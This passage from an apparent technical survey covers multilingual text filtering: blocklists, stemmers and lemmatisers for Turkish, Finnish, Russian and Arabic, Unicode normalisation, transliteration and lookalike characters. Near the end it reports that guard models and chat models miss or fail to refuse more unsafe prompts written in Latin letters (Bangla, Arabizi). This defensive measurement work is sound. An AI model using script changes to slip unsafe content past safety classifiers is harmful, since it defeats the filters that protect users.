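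### Blocklists in training data

Developers of language models apply similar lists to their web training data. *From Data to Device* (2026) notes that the software that produced C4, a widely used collection of web text, has an optional filter based on the original "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene" lists. The paper also describes a small German-first model whose developers removed profane content with word lists and excluded pages from blocked web addresses. The compiler of the volunteer collection recommends using its lists as one quality signal among several, as in the RedPajama training data.

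Missing word forms matter less on long pages than in chat, because a long harmful page has many chances to contain a harmful word in its listed dictionary form. A long page also has more chances to match an ambiguous entry by accident. If an entry wrongly matches one harmless word in 10,000 (an invented rate), a filter that discards any page with a match will remove about 10% of harmless 1,000-word pages. *No Language Left Behind* notes that its lists match Wikipedia articles on human biology and health, and cautions against assuming that the lists are suitable for moderating content. In a multilingual collection, filtering will remove more harmless text in languages with long or ambiguous lists and leave more harmful text in languages with short lists.

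Translation data allow a more selective rule, because each sentence is paired with one in another language. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small translation systems on differently filtered data and counted the toxic words in their output. Without filtering, ETOX detected 1,167 toxic words in Basque and 700 in Persian. When they removed every sentence pair whose two sides had different numbers of listed words, the counts fell to 129 and 80. Removing every pair with any listed word reduced the counts to 14 and 53. Translation quality in these two languages changed by no more than half a point on a 100-point scale.

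ETOX both filtered the training data and counted the toxic words that remained in the output. Any toxic form missing from the Basque list therefore stayed in the training data and went uncounted in the output. The drop from 1,167 to 14 applies only to listed forms, and the experiment could not measure how many unlisted forms the system still produced.

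## Reducing words to their base forms

A developer can make the filter reduce each word of a message to its base form and look that up, instead of adding word forms to the blocklist. The Finnish sentence *Kadulla oli kaksi autoa* ("There were two cars in the street") becomes *katu olla kaksi auto*, and a list with only *katu* and *auto* matches two of its words. The list stays short because a separate program handles the grammar, and such programs usually already exist for the larger languages.

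### Stemmers, dictionaries and analysers

A stemmer cuts endings off by rule without checking whether the remainder is a word. A lemmatiser returns the dictionary form, which often means replacing the old ending with a different one, as Mubarak (2017) points out in *Build Fast and Accurate Lemmatization for Arabic*. It can look that form up in a stored dictionary or work it out with a finite-state analyser, a program that combines a lexicon of base forms with rules for attaching suffixes. The simple stemmer in this table removes common inflectional endings and, in Arabic, clitics.

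| Input | Stemmer's output | Correct lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish *kitaplarımızdan*, "from our books" | *kitap* | *kitap* |
| Turkish *kitabı*, "the book" (object) | *kitab* | *kitap* |
| Finnish *kadulla*, "on the street" | *kadu* | *katu* |
| Russian *druz'yam*, "to friends" | *druz'* | *drug* |
| Russian *drugoy*, "other" | *drug* | *drugoy* |
| Arabic *wa-bi-kitābihim*, "and with their book" | *kitāb* | *kitāb* |
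| Arabic *kutub*, "books" | *kutub* | *kitāb* |

A stemmer needs no dictionary, so it can shorten newly coined words. Like prefix matching, it handles long chains of suffixes but not changes inside the stem. *Kadulla* and *katu* get different stems even if the developer runs the list through the same stemmer, because *katu* has no ending to remove. Linguists call this understemming. The opposite error, overstemming, merges different words. For example, *drugoy* loses its adjective ending and becomes the word for "friend".

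There are two kinds of Arabic stemmer. A root stemmer reduces a word to its three or four root consonants, which matches *kitāb*, "book", with *kutub*, "books", but also with *kātib*, "writer", and *maktab*, "office". A light stemmer removes only common prefixes and suffixes. *A review of sentiment analysis research in Arabic language* (2020) reports that many researchers recommend light stemming because it is faster and loses less meaning. However, a light stemmer does not match *kutub* with *kitāb*, and it can remove part of a stem that looks like a clitic. *Walad*, "boy", begins with the letter for "and", and *balad*, "country", begins with the letter for "with", so a stemmer that always removed these letters would reduce both words to *ld*.

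For Russian, pymorphy2 finds base forms by looking words up in a dictionary. Such dictionaries save space by grouping words that inflect alike. Pymorphy's *Morph UNIX* describes a format in which one record lists how to build every form of a paradigm. The lookup can return *drug* for *druz'yam* because the dictionary's compilers recorded the irregular plural.

A dictionary lookup can return more than one base form. Russian *stali* means "they became", but it is also a form of *stal'*, "steel". MorphRu, a port of pymorphy2, gives the verb a probability of 0.96 and the noun 0.04. If a filter's list contained "steel", the filter would never flag *stali* if it accepted only the most likely reading, and would always flag it if it accepted any reading. In the second case, about 96% of the flags would be wrong if those probabilities are right.

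### How a finite-state analyser works

Turkish and Finnish analysers usually rely on rules instead of stored paradigms. The classic design, two-level morphology, relates an underlying form to the written form. Oflazer gives the underlying form *ev+lAr+nHn*, which consists of "house", the plural and the genitive. The capital *A* stands for *a* or *e*, and *H* for *ı, i, u* or *ü*. Vowel harmony turns *A* into *e* and *H* into *i*, and another rule drops the first *n* of the genitive suffix because it follows a consonant. The result is *evlerin*, "of the houses".

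An analyser has to recover a word's parts from its spelling. *An Open, Extendible, and Fast Turkish Morphological Analyzer* (Yıldız, Avar and Ercan, 2019) describes one method. The program first looks for base forms that match the beginning of the word. It then adds permitted suffixes one at a time, applying the spelling rules at each step, until it has rebuilt the whole word. For *kitaplarımızdan* it finds *kitap*, plural, "our", "from". The program also stores the variant *kitab* under the same entry as *kitap*, so that it can recognise *kitabı*. The lexicon has to mark which words change like this, because *top*, "ball", keeps its *p* in *topu*.

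Turkish words also often have more than one analysis. On a news corpus of 433 million words, this analyser returned an average of 1.9 analyses per word, and Zemberek, a widely used open-source Turkish toolkit, returned about 2.5. Many of these differences don't matter to a filter. *Evin* can mean "of the house" or "your house", but its lemma is *ev* either way. The lemma of *koyun*, however, depends on whether it means "sheep", "of the bay" or the command "put". *Context Aware Lemmatization and Morphological Tagging Method in Turkish* (2025) presents models that choose the lemma according to the word's meaning. A filter that needs such a model loses some of the simplicity that makes blocklists attractive.

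Speed is not much of an obstacle. Yıldız and colleagues' analyser processed the 433 million words in 24 minutes, about 300,000 words a second. It stores and reuses the analyses of words it has already processed, which works because the analyses do not depend on the neighbouring words. For the same reason, it cannot identify which meaning of *koyun* the writer intended.

### Slang, new words and misspellings

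An analyser fails when a word's base form is missing from its lexicon. The lexicon of Yıldız and colleagues has 54,000 entries, of which 19,000 are proper nouns. Insults and slang change quickly, so a general lexicon may lack the words a moderator cares about. Some programs guess instead, as Pymorphy2 does when it predicts the paradigm of an unknown Russian word from its ending. This works for slang that inflects regularly.

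A moderator can also add the missing words, if the software allows it. Zemberek, TRmorph (another open-source Turkish analyser) and Yıldız and colleagues' own program keep their lexicons in text files that users can edit. An older parser by Sak and colleagues has its lexicon built into the compiled program, and Istanbul Technical University's analyser runs as a web service whose lexicon users cannot see or change. For each word added, the moderator also has to record whether its last consonant softens and whether it breaks vowel harmony, as *saat* ("hour") does in *saati*. But the moderator only has to do this for the words on the blocklist and harmless words that resemble them, which is far less work than describing the whole vocabulary.

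Misspellings cause a similar failure, since one wrong letter can leave the analyser unable to parse the word. Oflazer's spelling corrector finds roots that resemble the start of the misspelled word, then generates their suffixed forms, dropping each one once it differs too much from the input. For words with one extra, missing or wrong letter, or two swapped letters, the corrector found the intended Turkish word in 95% of cases and ranked it first in 74%. A filter that always used the first suggestion would therefore substitute the wrong word, or none, in about a quarter of these cases. Some of the wrong substitutions could turn a harmless typo into a listed word.

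### Generating the forms instead

A developer can also use the same knowledge to generate the forms of a listed root, or to build a pattern that accepts them, and leave the message as it is. *Turkish Delights* collected its examples with a crude version of this method, prefix matching on each word of a phrase. Prefix matching also catches unrelated words, but that mattered little because human annotators then read the results.

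*terlik.js* (badursun, 2026), an open-source profanity filter on GitHub, is a more selective version for Turkish. It contains 25 roots, 88 variants entered by hand and 83 suffixes, and a root marked as suffixable can take up to two suffixes in a row. By badursun's count, this covers more than 3,000 forms. If *kitap* were one of these suffixable roots, two suffixes would be enough to match *kitaplarda*, "in the books". *Kitaplarımızdan* has three, so the filter would catch it only if the suffix list included some of them already combined as a single entry.

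With 83 suffixes used singly or in pairs, one root could in principle take 1 + 83 + 83², or 6,973, different endings. Most of these do not exist in Turkish, so they do no harm, but some combinations of root and suffix spell an innocent word. A whitelist of 52 Turkish entries prevents some of these false matches, including *Amsterdam* and the words for "ambulance" and "civil servant". Turkish also has a dotted and a dotless *i*, which badursun treats as the same letter, so one obscene root matches the start of the common words for "tight" and "trouble". For this root, badursun adds no automatic suffixes and instead uses a hand-written list of longer forms.

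The developer of *terlik.js* reports 100% precision and 100% recall on Turkish in its recommended mode, from a test of 388 samples in four languages. Judging from the error rates for the other modes, only about 62 of those samples were harmless Turkish ones. Even with no false positives among 62 samples, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 5% at the 95% confidence level. The developer's test samples are also likely to resemble the cases the developer had in mind while writing the rules.

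The available Russian filters rely on dictionaries. *profanity-filter* (rominf, 2018), a GitHub library for English and Russian, gives a harmless example in which a list containing *dog* also catches *dogs*. The library can use pymorphy2 for Russian. It also compares distorted words with listed ones, but ignores dictionary words that only contain a listed word. It comes without accuracy figures. *django antimat* (ruscoder), an older package, requires pymorphy's dictionary, and users have to find their own list of swear words.

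A Russian developer could also use pymorphy2 to generate all the forms of *drug* and add them to the list. Unlike a fixed set of suffixes, this would include the irregular *druz'ya*. But the list would match a form in every possible reading, so *stali*, added as a form of "steel", would still match wherever it means "they became".

### How accurate the analysers are

Developers working with Finnish can choose between Omorfi, Voikko and the GiellaLT analyser. Researchers working with Arabic often use Farasa, MADAMIRA or CAMeL Tools. Accuracy scores for such programs are hard to compare, as the Turkish analysers show. Yıldız and colleagues attached suffixes to entries from their own lexicon, corrected some of the resulting words by hand, and checked whether each program could recover the base form.

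| Analyser | All 28,900 test words | 19,060 proper nouns | 5,970 words whose last consonant softens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yıldız and colleagues | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Zemberek | 69.6% | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| TRmorph | 63.3% | 78.7% | 33.9% |
| Sak and colleagues | 62.7% | 66.3% | 51.7% |

The test favours the program whose lexicon supplied the words, and two-thirds of the cases are names. The low scores in the last column are probably partly due to a difference in design. Yıldız and colleagues list many derived nouns as base forms, so an analyser that splits *gözlük*, "glasses", into *göz*, "eye", and a suffix could fail the test even if its grammatical analysis is correct. For a filter, though, stopping at *gözlük* is usually better, because an entry for "eye" should not match "glasses".

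None of this measures performance on chat or social media, where people write in dialect, leave out letters and join words that standard spelling separates. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) ran tweets through Farasa and also had to split off *yā*, the "O" used in addressing someone, which writers often attach to the following noun. An analyser that expects standard spelling may not recognise the joined word, and insults are often addressed directly to someone.

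### Whether base forms improve detection

Much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as search, where reducing words to a base form clearly helps. *Turkish Text Retrieval Experiments Using Lemur Toolkit* (2014) found improvements of up to 20%, with the best results from a stemmer based on Zemberek. The Finnish search experiments by Kettunen and colleagues also suggest a benefit.

Results for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, are mixed. *Preprocessing Impact on Turkish Sentiment Analysis* (2018) tested a word-list classifier and a trained one on movie and product reviews. Both improved considerably over the baseline, especially with stemming, emoji recognition and negation detection. *Comparison of Turkish Word Representations Trained on Different Morphological Forms* (2020) found instead that word embeddings trained on full forms did better than those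 trained on lemmas.

| Turkish embeddings trained on | Text classification accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full word forms | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Lemmas | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Pieces of words (SentencePiece) | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Turkish marks negation inside the verb. *Geldi* means "came" and *gelmedi* "did not come", and a lemmatiser reduces both to *gel-*. Losing the negation could explain part of the drop in sentiment accuracy, and this fits the 2018 result, where the researchers handled negation separately. It less obviously explains the 24-point drop in text classification, where lemmatiser mistakes may have contributed. A filter that lemmatises its input has the same problem, because a threat and a promise not to carry it out can share all their lemmas.

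*Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) offers a compromise between bare roots and full word forms. It uses labelled reviews to find the morphemes that best separate positive from negative texts, and keeps only those. This did better than either alternative, and the difference was statistically significant for reviews. The method needs both an analyser and labelled data, so it doesn't save work in languages that lack them.

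Work on detecting abusive Arabic has mostly combined several fixes. Husain (2020), in *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, noticed that hateful tweets often mention animals, and compiled a list of 335 animal names by hand. For "cat", the list includes masculine and feminine forms, duals, plurals and the words used in several dialects. The system replaces every listed name with the Arabic for "animal", which lemmatises one small area of vocabulary and also merges different animals into one word. The full system reached an F1 of 95% for hate speech and came first in a competition. It also converted emoji, normalised letters, removed common words and trained on letter sequences, so it is unclear how much the animal list contributed to the score.

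In tests on Arabic offensive-language data, six kinds of preprocessing helped traditional classifiers but not those based on BERT, a pretrained language model. These included letter normalisation, replacing dialect nouns with standard ones and replacing specific nouns with general ones. The effects also varied between data sets. None of the six was full lemmatisation, so this is indirect evidence about the value of base forms. A likely reason for the difference is that BERT has already learned from ordinary text how the forms of many words are related, and altered text is less like what it was trained on. Reducing words to base forms helps most when a filter looks words up in a list, and probably helps little when it uses a large pretrained model.

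Base-Inflection Encoding, which Samson Tan and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces each inflected word in a language model's input with its base form and a special symbol that preserves the grammatical information, so *books* becomes *book* followed by a plural symbol. They designed it for English, to help models with dialects whose inflections differ from the standard. Models that used it handled unusual inflections better and performed as well as before on standard text. English needs only a handful of these symbols, but a Turkish version would need several for *kitaplarımızdan* alone, including one for "our", and any mistake by the analyser that produced them would end up in the model's input.

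### The cost of the repair

Each of these methods requires someone to write rules or compile a dictionary for one language and then maintain that work. Even for Russian, it depends partly on volunteers. The developer of *profanity-filter* has archived it, and in *SteosMorphy*, daniilgorbenko (2025) offered a replacement for pymorphy2, which is described as "long-dead" in the title.

Languages with less funding have fewer such tools. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts who work on harmful-content detection or language tools, mostly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Twelve worked in universities, and four had experience in trust and safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Several said that existing stemmers and lemmatisers make more errors in languages where a root can take thousands of forms. A Tamil researcher described a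 sexual term, common in harassment, that stemmers often reduce to a word for "sprout", so the detection model misses it. Training the model on more labelled examples would not fix this, because the stemmer removes the term before the model receives the text.

The same researcher gave an example from spelling normalisation, the step that turns *baaaad* into *bad*. In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", but people stretch both into *aammaa*, "mother" in gendered insults and "yes" out of enthusiasm. An English-style rule that removes repeated letters cannot distinguish the two. Another Tamil expert found no program for labelling parts of speech when he began work in the early 2000s, and helped build the text collections needed for one from scratch. The resulting tools work poorly on the mixture of Tamil and English that people use online.

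Interviews like these can identify kinds of error but not how often they occur. All four languages also lack data, so the study cannot separate the effects of scarcity and morphology, though Shahid and colleagues argue that scarcity is only part of the problem. Some of the experts recommended programs that split words at real morpheme boundaries, and a Quechua linguist reported much better results with one. When the linguist's group approached Google about building language resources, the company suggested that they work as volunteers. Industry interviewees said their companies now prefer large AI models to their earlier linguistic methods, partly because using the models spares people distressing work. Shahid and colleagues doubt that the companies will change their approach without pressure from regulators.

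## Scripts, transliteration and Unicode

An analyser can reduce *kitaplarımızdan* to *kitap* only if the writer used standard Turkish spelling, and many people don't. They leave out marks that readers don't need, type on keyboards that lack some of their letters, or write their language in another alphabet. Because of these ordinary practices, the same grammatical form of a word can be written in several ways.

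Software stores text as code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters, and a blocklist filter compares those numbers. Any difference in code points can therefore prevent a match, even one that a reader would hardly notice or could not see.

### Marks and dots that writers leave out

Arabic writers usually omit short-vowel marks, but schoolbooks and religious texts include them, and other writers add one or two where a word might confuse the reader. *Kitāb*, "book", has four code points without the marks (كتاب) and six with them (كِتَاب). Developers can delete the marks from both the filter's word list and the text before comparing the two. This loses little, since most writers leave the marks out.

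Some Arabic letters also have variants that people use loosely. *Akh*, "brother", begins with an alef that carries a small sign called a hamza (أخ), but many people type a plain alef (اخ). Egyptian writers often leave the two dots off a final *yā*, so the name Ali (علي) looks the same as the word for "on" (على). A filter can convert each group of variants to a single letter, but then it can't distinguish Ali from "on" even in text from countries where writers keep the dots. Russian has a milder version of the problem. Most writers replace the letter ё with е, so *vsyo* (всё), "everything", looks like *vse* (все), "everyone".

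Fifteen Arabic letters have dots that distinguish them from other letters of the same shape, but some social media users leave the dots out. In *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, Rom and Bar (2021) observe that native speakers can usually still follow the text. Without dots, the words for "carpenter" (نجار) and "seas" (بحار) look the same. Rom and Bar removed the dots from the 30,000 words and word pieces in an Arabic language model's vocabulary, and 5,852 became redundant because they matched another entry. Removing the dots from a blocklist would let it match undotted words, but it could no longer tell many pairs like these apart.

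### Arabic and Russian in Latin letters

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. People began using it when phones did not properly support Arabic script, and they still use it now that phones do. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah et al., 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in 2025. Respondents said that Arabizi was faster to type, saved them from switching keyboards when they mixed languages, and let them write to people who could not read Arabic script, such as learners and some Arabs living abroad. More respondents had reduced their use of Arabizi than had increased it, and ten Egyptians had stopped using it. The researchers recruited through social media and academic mailing lists, so these figures do not represent whole countries.

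In Arabic typed in Latin letters, digits stand for sounds that English and French lack. Writers use 3 for ع and 7 for ح, partly because the shapes are similar. "My love" can be spelled *7abibi*, *7bibi* or *7abebe*, and a filter that strips digits before looking words up would damage all three spellings. A conversion table would have to vary by country, because 8 usually stands for *gh* in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia but for *h* in Algeria and Morocco.

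The survey also asked people to write common words in Arabizi. These are the answers for *qadīm* (قديم), "old".

| Country | Spellings, with the number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lebanon | *adim* (9), *2adim* (4), *kadeem* (1) |
| Tunisia | *9dim* (18), *gdim* (7), *kdim* (2), *9adim* (1), *gdime* (1) |

The two countries share no spelling, partly because people pronounce the first consonant differently. But within each country, most respondents chose the same spelling. A moderator could cover much of a dialect's usage with one or two spellings per word, but would have to collect them separately for each dialect. Long phrases vary more. Keleg and colleagues cite earlier work that found 69 spellings of "God willing" in Algerian comments.

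Converting Arabizi back into Arabic script would let a filter use its existing Arabic list. *Sexism detection* (2021), a study of Algerian social media, recommends this step before classification. It also recommends identifying the language first, because Arabizi shares its letters with French and English. The conversion involves guessing, since *matar*, for example, can mean "airport" or "rain".

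Russian has several official systems for writing names in Latin letters. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) gives Tchaikovsky's name as *Chaĭkovskii* in a scheme for English-speaking readers and *Čajkovskij* in the international standard ISO 9, which assigns letters so that software can reverse the conversion. People typing casually follow neither consistently. They may write *ulitsa* or *ulica* for "street", and *ulitsy*, *ulitsi* or *ulicy* for "of the street". Software cannot always recover the Russian letters from such spellings, because a casual writer's *y* may stand for ы or й.

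### Languages with two standard scripts

Serbian has two standard alphabets, and most readers use both. "Book" is *књига* in Cyrillic and *knjiga* in Latin letters. It is simplest for a filter to convert everything to Latin, because each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent. Converting to Cyrillic is less reliable, because *nj* usually represents the single letter њ but represents two letters, нј, in *injekcija* ("injection").

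Kazakhstan mostly uses Cyrillic. Its government has planned a move to Latin letters but has revised the proposed alphabet several times. The word *көше* ("street") is spelled *kóshe* in the 2018 version and *köşe* in the 2021 version. Many Kazakh speakers in China write the language in Arabic script. A filter for Kazakh needs either a converter for each of these systems or a separate word list for each.

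Even within a single official alphabet, people can type the same letter in different ways. Uzbek's Latin alphabet contains the letters *oʻ* and *gʻ*, and people type the mark after them as any of several apostrophes or accents. *UzbekTagger* (2023), a paper on a part-of-speech tagger, reports that software often splits words at that mark. *Oʻqituvchi*, "teacher", becomes *o* and *qituvchi*, and neither piece would match an entry for the whole word. The developers fixed this with one rule that converts every such mark after *o* or *g* to the same character, which works because a true apostrophe never follows those letters in Uzbek.

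### The Turkish *i*

English pairs lowercase *i* with capital *I*. Turkish has two separate letters, dotted *i* with capital *İ* and dotless *ı* with capital *I*. The correct lowercase form of *I* therefore depends on the language. The W3C guidance *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2021) uses the city name Diyarbakır as its example because it contains both letters.

Suppose a Turkish blocklist contains *kitap* and someone writes the word in capitals, KİTAP. The filter converts the message to lower case. Under Unicode's default rule, *İ* becomes two code points, an ordinary *i* and a combining dot. The result has six code points instead of five, so the lookup fails even though the two words may look identical on screen.

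| Text in capitals | After default lowercasing | After Turkish lowercasing | Blocklist entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| KİTAP, "book" | *kitap* with an extra dot | *kitap* | *kitap* |
| IŞIK, "light" | *işik* | *ışık* | *ışık* |
| DİYARBAKIR | *diyarbakir* with an extra dot | *diyarbakır* | *diyarbakır* |
| KITAP, typed without *İ* | *kitap* | *kıtap* | *kitap* |

The default rule fails on the first three lines and the Turkish rule on the fourth. The Turkish rules are simple enough to fit in a few lines of Unicode's *tr_Lower.txt*, but a programmer has to select them. In the programming language Ruby, the standard lowercasing command uses the default unless the programmer selects its Turkic option. Selecting that option for every message would turn English INFO into *ınfo*, so the filter would have to identify the language first, which is difficult for short or mixed messages.

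Developers can avoid the choice by converting all four letters to a plain *i* in both the list and the text. Every line of the table then matches. But the conversion also turns *sınır*, "border", into *sinir*, "nerve", and the developer of *terlik.js* had to write special rules for one root because of such a merger. The problem also affects language models. *Comparison of Pre-trained Language Models for Turkish Address Parsing* (2023) describes tokenizer errors that led the researchers to convert the letter by hand.

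People who type Turkish on an English keyboard also replace *ş, ç, ğ, ö* and *ü* with the nearest plain letters, as in *seker* for *şeker*, "candy". *Experiments to Improve Named Entity Recognition on Turkish Tweets* (2014) attributes 15 of its spelling-correction errors to such words, which were missing from its list of valid words. Replacing these letters with plain ones in both the list and the text works here too, but again makes some different words identical.

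### Forms times spellings

A list that contains every form of a word in every spelling needs roughly

entries = forms × spellings per form

Keleg and colleagues' Egyptian respondents produced an average of 5.3 different Arabizi spellings per word. At that rate, a hypothetical noun with ten common forms would need 53 entries in Latin letters as well as the ten in Arabic script. The averages for the other four countries ranged from 3.8 in Lebanon to 6.6 in Algeria. Only about 13 to 29 people spelled each word, so a larger survey would find more variants, though mostly rare ones. Clitics multiply the number of entries again because they also have several spellings.

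Coverage shrinks in the same way. Of 25 Egyptian answers for the word "law", 13 were *qanoon*. If a blocklist contains forms that account for 70% of a noun's uses, but only in a spelling that 52% of writers choose, it covers about 36% of the uses in Arabizi (0.70 × 0.52), assuming that the choice of spelling does not depend on the form. Adding the second most common spelling, *qanon*, raises the figure to 50%.

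Converting spellings before the lookup avoids most of this growth, because the developer writes one rule for a letter instead of one entry for every word that contains it. These rules save more entries in morphologically rich languages, where each form of a word would otherwise need its own entry.

### Unicode normalisation

Unicode often allows more than one sequence of code points for the same character. The first letter of Turkish *çocuk*, "child", can be a single code point or a plain *c* followed by a combining cedilla, so the word has either five or six code points. Normalisation converts these alternatives to one sequence. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, defines four ways to do this in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026).

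| Form | Method | Single-character *ç* becomes | Single-character *ﬁ* becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Separate letters from their marks and put the marks in a fixed order | *c* + cedilla | *ﬁ* |
| NFC | Do the same, then recombine where possible | *ç* | *ﬁ* |
| NFKD | Also replace formatting variants with ordinary characters | *c* + cedilla | *f* + *i* |
| NFKC | Do the same as NFKD, then recombine where possible | *ç* | *f* + *i* |

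Any of the four makes both versions of *çocuk* match if the filter applies it to both the list and the text. The two K forms also remove other encoding differences. Some old Arabic encodings gave each letter a separate code for each position in a word. NFKC converts these codes to the ordinary letter, while NFC leaves them unchanged. NFKC also converts the single character for *lj* in Croatian and Serbian, as in *ljeto* ("summer"), to two ordinary letters.

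*Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports that even professionally prepared text collections can be inconsistently normalized. In one of its experiments, applying NFKC to the training and test data raised a grammar-analysis program's accuracy by 0.29 percentage points. The gain is small, but normalization takes almost no effort.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms lowercases capitals, supplies missing dots, removes Arabic vowel marks or converts between alphabets. They also leave the stray dot in lowercased KİTAP, since Unicode has no single character for a small *i* plus that dot.

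The K forms also discard information, such as by turning 8½ into 81/2, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying them blindly. In practice they change little ordinary text. *SentencePiece* (2018), which describes a widely used tokenizer, gives NFKC as the tokenizer's default. In *Morpheus* (2026), two tokenizers that normalise their input reproduced 98.7% of 5,000 lines of Turkish exactly. The failures involved superscripts, ellipses, and unusual or repeated spaces. A filter can also normalise a temporary copy and leave the original message unchanged.

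Applying NFD and then deleting every combining mark is more damaging. This "accent stripping" does little harm in English and is useful in Arabic, where it removes both vowel marks and the hamza. In Finnish it turns *sää*, "weather", into *saa*, "gets". In Russian it turns *moy* (мой), the singular "my", into the plural *moi* (мои). Hindi writes some vowels as combining marks, so *kul* (कुल), "total", becomes *kal* (कल), "tomorrow". Accent stripping still doesn't convert Turkish *ı* to *i*, because Unicode treats *ı* as a separate letter rather than an *i* without its mark.

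### Characters that look alike

Normalisation also treats identical-looking letters from different alphabets as different characters. The Latin *c* and the Russian *с* share a key on the usual Russian keyboard, so someone who switches layouts too late can type *сок*, "juice", with a Latin first letter without seeing any difference.

Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), provides a method for finding such lookalikes. The software reduces each string to a "skeleton" in four steps:

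1. Apply NFD.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace each character with the representative of its group of lookalikes, using a published table.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. In the table, Russian *с* maps to Latin *c*, so both versions of *сок* produce the same skeleton. The full method first puts the characters in display order, which matters for Arabic and Hebrew.

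The method was built for domain names, user names and other identifiers, where rejecting a lookalike does little harm. False matches do more harm in running text. Russian *сор*, "litter", has the same skeleton as English *cop*, so a blocklist entry for one would match the other in a chat that mixes the languages. The Unicode Consortium cautions that checks for whole-word lookalikes are likely to flag many legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic.

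Skeletons also erase marks that carry meaning. A Hebrew sign that identifies a consonant and another that identifies a vowel both become the same dot. Persian uses an invisible character to stop two letters from joining, and step 2 deletes it, even though it is the only difference between the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" in an example from W3C. The method also does not help with Arabizi or romanised Russian, because *druz'ya* and *друзья* sound alike but do not look alike.

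### How classifiers perform

Classifiers that learn from text don't need an exact match, but they can still fail on spellings that were rare in their training data. Rom and Bar tested this on undotted Arabic. They trained CAMeLBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, on ordinary text for sentiment analysis and name recognition, then ran it on the same test sentences with and without dots. They scored sentiment analysis by the average F1 for positive and negative tweets, and name recognition by F1.

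| Test text and repair | Sentiment | Recognising names |
|---|---|---|
| With dots | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Without dots | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Without dots, dots removed from the vocabulary | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Without dots, undotted versions added to the vocabulary | 65.03 | 71.68 |
| Dots restored by a translation model | 68.27 | 67.97 |

The sentences and their grammar stayed the same, so morphology cannot explain the drop. The tokenizer did not recognise the undotted letters and treated the words as unknown. Changing the vocabulary recovered most of the loss without retraining, which suggests that the letters' absence from the vocabulary did more harm than the ambiguity. *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness* (2026) supports that reading with its finding that language models trained from the start on Arabic text with remapped letters performed nearly as well as those trained on standard text.

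Large models can also use context to fill in missing dots. *A Tale of Two Scripts* (2025) had GPT-4o correct automatic conversions of Judeo-Arabic, which is Arabic in Hebrew letters, into Arabic script. Overall accuracy was 90.4% with the original dots and 86.4% without them. Accuracy fell more for words that had contained dotted letters, from 93.4% to 72.1%, and it fell to 31.5% for words with several such letters.

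In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of variation in one experiment. They trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and asked them easy multiple-choice questions in English, Turkish, Persian, Italian and Chinese. Native speakers then rewrote the questions in ways that people actually write. The accuracy drops below are relative to each model's original accuracy and averaged over the 14 models.

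| Change to the questions | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different word forms, non-English | 4% |
| Foreign keyboard or Latin letters, non-English | 31% |
| Optional or wrong accents and vowel marks, non-English | 44% |
| Decorative Unicode characters, English | 53% |

A 31% drop would take a model from 80% correct to about 55%. In this test, changes of script and marking lowered accuracy far more than changes of word form. However, the test began with only 40 questions and did not involve harmful text. The only tokenizer that the paper says applies NFKC lost just 11% on decorative characters, which is good evidence for normalising. Model size mattered little. Versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%.

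Real messages show a similar pattern. *Script Gap* (2025) had language models sort messages in Indian languages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The four best models wrongly put 12.8% of non-emergencies in the last group when the messages were in native script, and 25.2% when they were in Latin letters. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that F1 on such messages was 5 to 12 points lower for romanised text in six Indian languages.

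The best-controlled comparison for safety filters is in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,049 test prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, and used a translation model to rewrite each one in Latin letters without changing the words. They gave both versions to six general language models and three guard models. They also trained a small classifier, also called BanglaShield, on native-script, romanised and mixed-language prompts.

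| Classifier | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Two of the three guard models missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters. The third, Llama Guard 3, missed slightly fewer, but it may also have flagged more harmless prompts, which the miss rate doesn't measure. Among the language models, Gemma 4 hardly changed (47.4% to 49.1%), while Command A+ rose from 49.2% to 87.8%. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) likewise found that three of five chat models refused far fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi than in Standard Arabic.

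Rich morphology cannot explain the difference between the two columns, because the Bangla prompts had the same words and grammar in both scripts. Scarce data might, since most guard models are trained on little romanised Bangla. BanglaShield's results suggest that training on both scripts largely solves the problem, but this requires labelled data for one more language. Its miss rates also probably make it look better than it is. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test set, 576 were product reviews that the researchers had turned into customer-support requests with fixed templates, and a classifier could learn to recognise those templates instead of what makes a request safe.

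## How subword tokenizers split inflected words

Rom and Bar's classifier failed on undotted Arabic mainly because its tokenizer's vocabulary did not include the undotted letters. Guard models and other classifiers built on language models also receive inflected words as tokens, and two forms of the same word can have no tokens in common.

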